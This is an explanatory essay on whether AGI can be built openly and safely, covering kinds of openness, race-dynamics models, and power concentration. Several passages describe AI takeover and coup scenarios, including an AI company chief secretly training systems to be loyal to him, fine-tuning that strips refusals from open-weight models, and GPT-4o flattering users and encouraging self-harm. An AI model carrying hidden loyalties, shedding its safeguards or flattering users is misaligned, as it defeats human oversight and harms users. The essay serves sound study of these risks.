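# Can Safe AGI for All of Humanity Be Developed Openly?

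## The mission, the kinds of openness, and how they can conflict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of what people do with their minds, not only the few tasks it was designed for. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, exists to build it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded the organisation in 2015, saying they hoped that AGI would benefit everyone and that they could share their work openly. Critics replied almost at once that sharing the means to build AGI might defeat the goal of building it safely. The dispute continues, partly because people use both "benefits all of humanity" and "open" to mean several different things.

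OpenAI set out its aim most fully in its 2018 Charter, a short list of principles. The Charter describes OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition if it does most such work better than people, largely without direction, regardless of how it works internally. It may still do some jobs badly. Looser definitions are common. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* (2026), for instance, describes AGI as AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level, which a system could arguably do while a person still told it what to do next.

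OpenAI adds in the Charter that it would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. So the mission concerns an outcome for the world, and the Charter does not tie it to any one way of sharing the technology. When OpenAI wrote the Charter, it was publishing most of its research, and it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. OpenAI repeated the mission in almost the same words in its June 2026 public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026).

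### What it could mean to benefit everyone

Saying that AGI benefits all of humanity could mean that everyone may use it. It could also mean that everyone shares in its proceeds, through cheaper goods, taxes or public payments, even if they never use it, or that everyone is spared its dangers.

None of these guarantees the others. A company could give everyone a free account and keep all of the profit. A government could tax that company and send each citizen a cheque, while only a few licensed laboratories ran the system. Someone with both the account and the cheque could still die in an epidemic that another user engineered with the system's help. Unlike use, protection from danger also matters to people who choose not to use AGI, because other people's use can still harm them.

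All of these senses appear in OpenAI's recent statements. Altman, its chief executive, published five principles in April 2026. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that OpenAI wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, that governments should consider new economic models so that everyone can share in the value AI creates, and that OpenAI will work with others on new risks, such as models that make pathogens easier to create. These senses can conflict even within one short text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman give human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

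### What a developer can share

Openness can be divided in a similar way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), described it as "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions". A vector is a list of numbers, one for each dimension, so there is often no natural way to rank two laboratories by overall openness. For example, one might publish all its papers but none of its plans, while the other does the reverse.

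A developer can make a separate decision about each of these:

- research, meaning papers about algorithms and scientific findings
- source code, the programs that train a model or run it
- data, the text, images and other material from which the model learns
- weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which suffice to run it on adequate hardware
- safety methods, including techniques for controlling a system and analyses of how it might go wrong
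- capabilities, that is, what the developer's systems can do now and what it expects them to do soon
- goals, plans and governance: what the developer is trying to build, and who inside it decides

Each kind of openness comes in degrees. Bostrom's extreme case is a laboratory that keeps webcams and microphones on at all times, so that outsiders can listen to research conversations and management meetings. Nobody was doing that in 2017, though researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences.

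Bostrom was writing mainly about papers and source code, and did not list weights separately. Weights have since become central to the argument, partly because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without that expense.

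A developer can also release only part of a single item on the list. In *Clopen AI*, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) separates technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards), then suggests splitting the code itself. A developer could publish an AGI's objective function, which specifies what the system tries to achieve, and withhold the optimisation code it uses to get there. The public could then examine the system's goal without getting the code for pursuing it. Today's language models are harder to split this way, because the same weights hold a model's tendencies and its abilities.

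Developers also choose when to release a model. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms between releases. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) calls this staged release.

### From hosted service to full release

The openness of a finished model depends on how much of it users can access. Solaiman distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, including staged release. Bengio and colleagues use a later scale that omits staged release and separates two kinds of access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to a model on someone else's servers. One kind allows fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data. Fine-tuning can both add abilities to a model and remove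 restraints.

The table uses Bengio and colleagues' scale and examples. The example of a fully open model, GPT-NeoX from the research collective EleutherAI, comes from the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

| Level of access | What a user can do | What a user cannot do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer announces | Use or test the model | Flamingo (Google) |
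| Hosted access | Use the model through the developer's own application or website | Connect it to other software, or retrain it | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from a program and build products on the answers | Retrain the model, or keep it if the host withdraws it | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Adapt the model with new data on the host's servers | Take the adapted model away | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
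| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and alter the model on any adequate hardware | Repeat the training, or inspect the training data | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study the data and repeat the training | Lawfully use it for purposes that the licence forbids | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this, for any purpose | Avoid the cost of the hardware | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

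The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so others can use it only through a hosted service, if at all. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models, for example, have restrictive licence terms and come with code for running them but not for training them. Specialists disagree about exactly which components a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. For this reason, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) treats the choice between open and closed as a false dichotomy, and links the benefits and risks of a release to the combination of components it includes.

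How much a user can learn about a model also depends on how open it is. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure. The procedure may include filters or more than one model, and the user can't tell whether it does. With an open-weight model, the user can see the probability that the model assigns to every possible next piece of text.

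The largest step in the table is from an API to a download, because a downloaded model can run without the host. A host can run safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train some of these into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. Others work around the model, such as filters on requests and answers, customer identity checks, and staff who close abusers' accounts. Someone who has the weights can skip the filters and use fine-tuning to weaken or remove the refusals. They can also adapt the model to a language its developer neglected, or run it on a private machine so that sensitive records never leave the building.

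A host can also reverse a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served through ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it released in August 2025 and that, by the paper's count, people were downloading over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not recall the copies. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still use and share it.

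A developer does not fully control where on this scale its model ends up. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Some developers let only approved researchers download a model, but Solaiman notes that researchers share things with one another, and the developer cannot watch every copy.

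### The control problem and the political problem

Bostrom divides the long-term difficulty with very advanced AI into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions that AI empowers use it for the common good.

Solving the control problem does not solve the political problem, or the reverse. If a dictator had a perfectly obedient system, the control problem would be solved, but everyone else would face a very large political problem. A well-meaning international body might still have a control problem if its system pursued something nobody had asked for. Misuse of a downloaded model is mostly a political problem, because when someone removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the model is doing what the person controlling it wants.

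Supporters see openness as a remedy for the political problem because no company or government can keep the technology's power for itself if everybody has it. Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. But openness may worsen the control problem, because a developer whose rivals have the same technology may be unable to slow down for safety without falling behind. Whether this apparent conflict in OpenAI's original plan is real depends partly on the kind of openness, since publishing goals or safety methods need not help a competitor the way publishing code might. It also depends on how much outsiders can help make a system controllable once they can examine it.

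A company can make a model widely available without releasing any of its components. It might offer the model free to everyone through a website while keeping the weights, code and data private. It could then block dangerous requests and repair faults quickly, but it could also start charging or shut out a country. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* (2026) observes that Altman's principles are about this kind of access. He contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by the people, and does not offer a variety of competing providers as another option, so OpenAI could give everyone access to AGI and remain the central supplier.

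A model can also be open without being widely available. A developer can post the weights of a very large model for anyone to download, but most people will lack a machine that can run it and will depend on another company to host it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory here means formal models of a race between developers and arguments about many people having a dangerous technology. It can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumption matters most, but not whether the assumptions are true of actual companies.

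Experiments can test whether a safeguard in a downloadable model withstands a particular attack. A safeguard's failure is more informative than its success, because one successful attack that takes few resources is enough to show that the safeguard does not hold, while a safeguard that has survived twenty attacks may still fail against the next.

Observing released models shows what people have done with them, but with large gaps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes developers relying on indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable hosted systems, when they cannot see how a downloaded model is used. When a harm does come to light, the usual measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Estimating it requires judging what would have happened without the release. Bengio and colleagues warn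 that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in risk.

The developers' record can show how well their stated intentions predicted their conduct once money and rivals were involved. But there are few such companies, and much of what outsiders know about events inside them comes from the companies' own accounts. Untried proposals for partial openness are even weaker evidence, because they show only that an arrangement is conceivable and perhaps what its drawbacks would be. Most of the experiments and observations concern models well short of the AGI that the Charter describes, so anyone who applies them to AGI needs to argue that greater capability would not change the result.

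## How openness affects a race to build AGI

Bostrom's main argument against openness is that it would shrink the gap between the leading AI developer and its rivals, and the leader may need that gap to make its system safe. He had published research and code in mind, and the argument changes for downloadable weights.

### Why a developer might need a lead

AI developers differ in their algorithms, code, data and computing power. If they all have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in data and computing power. More of them can then build systems close to the best in existence, and the leader is not far ahead.

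Bostrom next supposes that developers cannot finish solving the control problem in advance, because part of the work depends on the details of the completed system. In his example, this part takes six months after everything else works. A leader that is a year ahead can stop to do the work and still be first, but if it is only two months ahead, its closest rival will have a working system four months before the safe one is ready. The leader must then either skip the work or risk leaving the outcome to someone less careful.

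A small lead is also a problem if safety measures reduce an AI's performance instead of delaying its development. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a close rival would lose its lead by using the safe AI. One far ahead of everyone else could accept the slower speed for a while and use the time to look for a better control method or negotiate an agreement against launching the unsafe kind.

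Bostrom expects that if enough competitors are near the frontier, at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that a large group will find it harder to agree on restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point, citing a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Many of those programmes presumably had little chance of building AGI, so the number of serious competitors was probably much smaller.

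The argument is weaker if most control work can be done before the system is finished. Openness could even help. Bostrom thinks outsiders may contribute more to safety than to capability, because developers fool themselves more easily about how safe their system is than about what it can do. If outside researchers cut the final six months of control work to two, a three-month lead would be enough. Bostrom does not estimate the size of either effect, and it is hard to see how anyone could have in 2017.

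The effect of openness also depends on when a laboratory publishes. Algorithms that it publishes years before AGI would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing them may not narrow the lead at that stage. A laboratory could therefore publish early and stop later. But rivals who know that it can stop have little reason to believe that it will share AGI with them, and Bostrom regards the hope of such sharing as one of the main reasons for openness.

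### Whether it would be good to get there sooner

Openness might also bring AGI sooner. If one developer publishes more, progress probably speeds up, because others can build on its work. The effect is less clear if a law or professional norm makes everyone publish, because laboratories would duplicate less of one another's work but might also invest less if they could not profit from their own ideas.

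Whether speed is good depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could greatly extend lives, someone who gives priority to people alive today has a strong reason to want it soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about whether humanity survives than about getting the benefits a few years earlier.

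For this second person, faster progress could be good or bad. It would leave less time for safety research, which Bostrom expected to benefit less than other AI research from extra openness because it would be fairly open anyway. But a superintelligence that arrived sooner might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that would otherwise have happened first.

Bostrom gives this less weight than the argument about leads, because he expects a little more openness to have only a modest effect on when AGI arrives. But whether one prioritizes present or future people also affects the argument about leads. A close race makes it more likely that many people get some share of AGI's benefits. If those benefits are enormous, going from no share to a small one helps a person far more than going from a small share to a large one. So someone who cares mainly about people now alive might accept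 a closer race and its extra risk.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander made a similar case against openness in *Should AI Be Open?*, a 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, soon after OpenAI's founders announced their plans. He imagines a race between two researchers. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, while Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test the system for as long as it takes.

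Dr. Amoral would win a fair race, because building an AI is quicker without years of testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. Publication removes that advantage and lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon a superintelligence is launched. Dr. Good works out the principles of AI and posts his results online, but holds off building a superintelligence. Dr. Amoral downloads the results, runs them on a supercomputer and launches the system while Dr. Good is still testing.

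Alexander says this argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in something like weeks. The second is that the control problem is hard, so a system needs long, careful testing before anyone can trust it. He accepts that if progress is slow and control is easy, many people will probably have AIs of similar strength, and OpenAI's plan to spread them widely makes the most sense.

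The mixed cases are less clear. If takeoff were fast and control easy, Dr. Amoral's system would do what he wanted, and the danger would come from his goals. Alexander thinks this too would be a reason not to hand over the research. If takeoff were slow and control hard, people might notice faults in weak systems while they could still fix them, though in a close race they could be tempted not to. Unfortunately, Alexander says little about this case, even though it is plausible.

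His main evidence for a fast takeoff came from evolution. He wrote that it took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to modern people with nuclear weapons. He suggested that the hard part may be reaching the intelligence of a cow. After that, a programmer might reach human level by changing the number of simulated neurons in the code, and superintelligence by adding another zero to that number.

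### What the need for compute changes

Scaling up AI turned out to be expensive. In August 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he and other critics had objected to OpenAI's plan because they "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms, which could leak, and that anyone with a copy could then become a leading laboratory.

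In practice, developers make stronger models mostly by using more compute to train them. Someone who downloads a model's weights can use it, but needs another huge training run to make a better one. So if Dr. Good releases his weights, Dr. Amoral gets Dr. Good's last model but not the means to overtake him. Alexander says people can use such a model "but not improve upon it". That is slightly too strong, because fine-tuning can add abilities, though it falls far short of training a successor.

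Alexander's revision works less well for research. If Dr. Good keeps his weights private but publishes a better training method, an amateur still can't do much with it. But a large company or a government can use the method on its own chips, perhaps with improvements, and Bostrom's argument requires only one such rival. Bostrom had already said that compute and data would separate developers once they shared their algorithms. Alexander's revision therefore reduces the number of people who could be Dr. Amoral, but not to zero. It also suggests that publishing a training method may do more to make a race close than releasing a finished model, even though a finished model is easier to misuse.

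If AI systems become good at AI research, a downloaded model might help to design its own successor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, includes a formula that gives some idea of how far compute would still protect the leader. In it, the pace of progress depends on the capability of a laboratory's current model multiplied by the square root of its research compute. Suppose the leader releases its best model and then pauses for six months. A group using that model with a hundredth of the leader's compute would advance at a tenth of the leader's former pace, making about eighteen days' worth of progress in those six months. A company with a quarter of the compute would advance at half the pace and make three months' worth.

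Gan assumes the square root rather than measuring it, but any formula of this general shape implies that scarce compute holds back amateurs much more than near-equals. Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, which would give closed developers some time to prepare if open-weight models became dangerous. But a closed developer deciding whether to pause must also consider other closed developers, who may be much closer.

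### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the trade-off between speed and safety. The model has no variable for openness, but openness would affect some of its variables.

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has some capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but a more capable team can take more of them without falling behind. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

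A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The paper calls e enmity, but it measures only how much a team loses when a rival builds a safe AI, and need not involve hostility. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the safe AI, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and let D be the leader's lead (the paper writes it as Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when

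s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the leader can take precautions up to D/e before the follower has a reason to undercut it. Safety cannot exceed 1, which makes the leader's choice

s = min(1, D/e).

This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Some examples show how it behaves:

| Lead, D | Enmity, e | Leader's safety, s | Chance of disaster |
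|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

Halving the lead raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Halving enmity as well brings it back to 60%. Unless the leader is already completely safe, the risk depends only on the ratio of the lead (D) to enmity (e).

Openness could change both the lead, D, and the enmity, e. Sharing code reduces D, as Bostrom argues. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce e. Bostrom made a related point in 2017, that developers who expect to share in AI's benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. On this model, openness makes the race safer if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. The model also gives a reason to look for ways to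 reduce e without reducing D. For example, a binding promise to share profits would make losing less damaging without giving the follower any code.

Every team in the model understands the danger and would hate a disaster as much as the others would, so none of them resembles Dr. Amoral in Alexander's story. Even so, the leader takes few precautions if its lead is small.

### More teams and more information

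The paper also calculates the average risk when the lead isn't fixed in advance. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. Raising μ lowers the risk unless the risk is already zero, so if openness lowers μ by making the teams more even, it increases the risk.

For μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

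| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With public information, extra teams increase the danger because they narrow the average capability gap between the top two, from μ/3 with two teams to μ/6 with five. Extra teams also increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. But if each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

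More surprisingly, teams in the model that know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know more. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. When μ and e are both low, though, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Bostrom cites this model as a reason to be cautious about publishing capabilities, even when the publication would not help anyone build an AI.

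These percentages cannot be applied directly to real companies, because nobody knows how to measure a lead or a level of safety on the paper's scale. The model also assumes that a single winner takes everything and that each team chooses its level of safety only once, so a team cannot see a rival slow down and decide to slow down too. The results about information depend heavily on this last assumption.

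### What changes when developers can respond to each other

Several models from 2025 and 2026 let developers adjust as the race goes on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. As long as the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

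A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. When both firms advance together, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger of racing to one number, the effective hazard, and find three possibilities:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Both would rather take the risk than hold development to the speed of safety work.
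- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing is an equilibrium, and so is pacing, in which the firms keep level with safety knowledge. Each firm does better if both pace, but may not want to slow down alone.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because a firm would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did.

In the middle range, a leader can sometimes slow down, let its rival catch up, and then pace together with it, which Bostrom feared would be impossible. This works only if the leader expects the rival to slow down after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down loses only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make the leader race.

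*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows the same general pattern in a simpler game, where two developers can each be always safe or always unsafe. If the model's maximum probability of disaster is below about 52%, both choose to be unsafe, and if it is above 92%, both choose to be safe. Between those thresholds, either outcome can last. The thresholds depend on the payoffs the researchers chose, but they are notably high.

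Information has a different effect here from the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm finds out that its rival has improved a model internally. A longer delay lets the rival build a bigger lead in secret, so for part of the middle range the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. This favours openness about capabilities, which doesn't require publishing weights or code.

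More transparency does not always help stop a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop permanently but do not fully trust each other to be rational. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster news lets one firm's stop persuade the other to follow, but it also means each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. With moderate trust, a small improvement in transparency can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, and only a larger improvement restores it.

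Some real developers seem to be in this position. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. He considers a race already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms everyone equally. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and the expected harm to each side from a catastrophe is 100, whoever deploys first. The winner can expect −90 and the loser −100, so each side still wants to win. Raising the expected harm to 1,000 does not weaken that incentive, because the winner and the loser would still be harmed equally.

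This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's result because a developer in Tan's race cannot avert the catastrophe by holding back. As Tan notes, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation could be stable if the cost of misaligned AGI exceeded the advantage of moving first, but they modelled a choice made before the race began. One of Tan's remedies, giving the loser part of the prize, is close to reducing e in the older model and again does not require anyone to share the technology.

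### When everyone publishes everything

Gan's model provides the best theoretical case for sharing research itself. In the model, three laboratories each choose how much of their compute to use for improving their models. A laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

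The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. Here too, the chance of catastrophe generally rises with the number of laboratories, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

Gan then supposes that every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately. None can get ahead of the others, so working faster no longer improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research also speeds up the whole industry, so each laboratory weighs the full danger against the benefit of AGI arriving earlier. The laboratories slow down to the 69-month pace without a rule requiring it. Bostrom worried that compulsory openness might weaken the incentive to invest in research, and in Gan's model much of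 the gain in safety comes from that weaker incentive.

Complete equality is very safe in Gan's model, but in *Racing to the Precipice* two exactly equal teams take no precautions at all. The results differ because a team in the older model can still win by cutting safety, while in Gan's model each laboratory's safety spending is fixed and any progress it makes goes to everyone. Gan's result therefore depends on laboratories sharing everything that could put one of them ahead. If they shared only most of it, they could end up close together with something still to race for.

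Gan lists several ways openness falls short in practice. A laboratory that publishes after a delay keeps a head start, private research gives it a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals can read the findings without publishing their own. OpenAI's original plan had a similar gap. Slate Star Codex quotes Altman explaining in 2015 that anyone could take and repurpose OpenAI's work without having to share the result.

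## Whether AGI is safer with many holders or few

Even if developers reach AGI without a disaster, someone must still decide who gets it. OpenAI's founders wanted as many holders as possible. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015, as quoted by Bostrom, that the best defence against misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it, so that no small group could have "AI superpower". Musk and Altman also expected many AIs to keep a dangerous one in check. Supporters of open weights add that outsiders find flaws that a developer's own staff miss. Each claim is plausible, but some support sharing AGI among several institutions better than they support giving it to everyone.

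### What a small group could do with AGI

Even a dictator today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state, and most of the public to keep working. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), security forces restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders, overthrow it, or stand aside while others do. Replacing these forces with machines would weaken these restraints, and better surveillance might let a state stop protests before they had any effect.

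*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how someone could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. The chief executive of an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him and to pass that loyalty on to each new generation, until some of them were running military equipment. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and hack into other people's systems.

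Davidson and colleagues also estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run an AI workforce equivalent to between 1 million and 10 billion humans, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain. They base this on a projection that the company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second, and an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The AI workers would not need sleep, and they might not alert journalists to a planned coup. A coup might need far fewer workers than this, because, as Davidson and colleagues note, some have succeeded with only a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

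A small lead could also become a large one if growth keeps speeding up, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out. Suppose one country's economy doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on, and another country follows the same path a year later. The leader starts only 5% larger than the other country, but after five doublings it is 2.6 times as large. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the leader would still be 5% larger.

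Outsiders might not notice in time, since a company can use a model internally without releasing it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a company could use such a model to acquire cyberweapons and intelligence analysis that rival a state's, without the democratic checks a state faces.

Alexander was much less worried about this in his 2015 post on Slate Star Codex. He argued that governments break up companies that become too powerful, so an AI user could overpower a government only with an AI that could defeat the US military before anyone in government could respond. He thought this would mean a fast takeoff, after which nobody would control the AI for long. This is a good reply to the fear that a company will slowly get too rich. It is weaker against Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, because the person seizing power might already lead the government, or might have put AI loyal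 to them into the army before anyone saw a reason to act.

Openness makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead, but it could also help a small group to win. Bostrom shows this with a simple model in which building AGI takes several key ideas and every researcher is equally likely to find each one. Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding a given idea in the time available. A team of ten then has a 63% chance, about 6.6 times as high. If everyone works in secret and must find three ideas, the team is about 290 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all (6.6 cubed). If everyone publishes and only one idea remains, the ratio falls to 6.6. Openness therefore improves the chances of a lone researcher, who may be no more trustworthy than a large company.

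If compute is the scarce input instead, openness gives more influence to whoever can buy compute. Bostrom expects this to favour existing governments and people who are already wealthy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that compute, data and expertise still create hierarchies among users of today's downloadable models. Open models seem to give closed ones some competition. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), usage in one marketplace shifts between them as their relative prices and capabilities change. But limiting what a company can charge is a much weaker check on its power than preventing it from taking over a country. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts the spread of power among the benefits of open weights, but does not settle whether a developer should release any particular frontier model.

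Davidson and colleagues also oppose making everything public, though they think most capabilities could be public with negligible risk. They would usually share strategic ability widely, give hacking ability first to people who secure critical systems, and keep military abilities within government under the oversight of several bodies. They most want to avoid one person or group having sole access. Even going from one holder to several, who can watch one another, would do a lot to prevent this.

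Spreading AGI from several holders to everyone could even make some coups easier. A 2026 forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, predicts that competitors and eventually open models will match Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. A small group could then disrupt important computer systems at a chosen moment with less expertise, and so with fewer allies.

### Whether many AIs could contain a dangerous one

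Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether they would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil. Altman answered, in a passage Slate Star Codex quotes, that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones. He thought "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

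Altman's comparison with human society works best if the AIs do what their users want. Alexander objected that this was in doubt. If nobody can control a very capable AI, giving one to every good person does not put good people in charge.

In a related objection, Bostrom argues that other AIs can restrain a rogue one only if they do not have the same flaw. Openness makes it easier for developers to build their AIs from the same code, and if they do, a flaw that makes one uncontrollable may be present in all of them.

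Suppose each of ten AIs has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. If ten developers design them independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one is dangerous, but only a one in 10 billion chance that all of them are. If they are ten copies of one design, the chance of any danger is 10%, but every copy shares the flaw if it exists, so no sound AI is left to help. Diversity therefore makes it more likely that some AI goes wrong, but also more likely that another can respond. Whether diversity is safer depends on whether the sound AIs can stop a dangerous one before it does serious harm.

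Even AIs that keep one another in check may not act in humans' interests. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human-like species that once shared the planet. AIs might also do harm by interacting in unexpected ways, as simple trading programs did in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

According to Bostrom, Altman's answer would work if different developers gave their AIs different goals, no AI or coalition were strong enough to take control, and the AIs competed to serve people as companies compete for customers. But companies compete under a state that can enforce the law. Without a state stronger than the AIs, Bostrom suggests, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to stay safe by siding with a powerful neighbour.

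Davidson and colleagues make the more modest proposal that, if several projects have AI of similar strength, an army, for example, could use systems from different projects to monitor one another. One developer's secretly loyal AI could then do less damage. This requires at least a few independent developers. A million downloads of one model would not be enough, because every copy would have whatever loyalty the developer had trained into the original.

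### What outsiders can find

Outsiders might also make AI safer by examining it before anyone relies on it. Secrecy prevents them from improving either safety or capability, but Bostrom thinks their help may matter more for safety. They may correct a developer's self-deception, and their motives may be less selfish. People with no stake in the company may be more willing than its staff to spend time on safety, because a safer AI benefits everyone, while a more capable one mainly benefits its owner.

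The argument about motives favors secrecy instead if a developer is unusually altruistic, because outsiders would then dilute its concern for safety. Bostrom adds that most groups will think they are unusually altruistic whether or not they are. A developer should therefore be suspicious if it cites its own altruism as a reason for secrecy.

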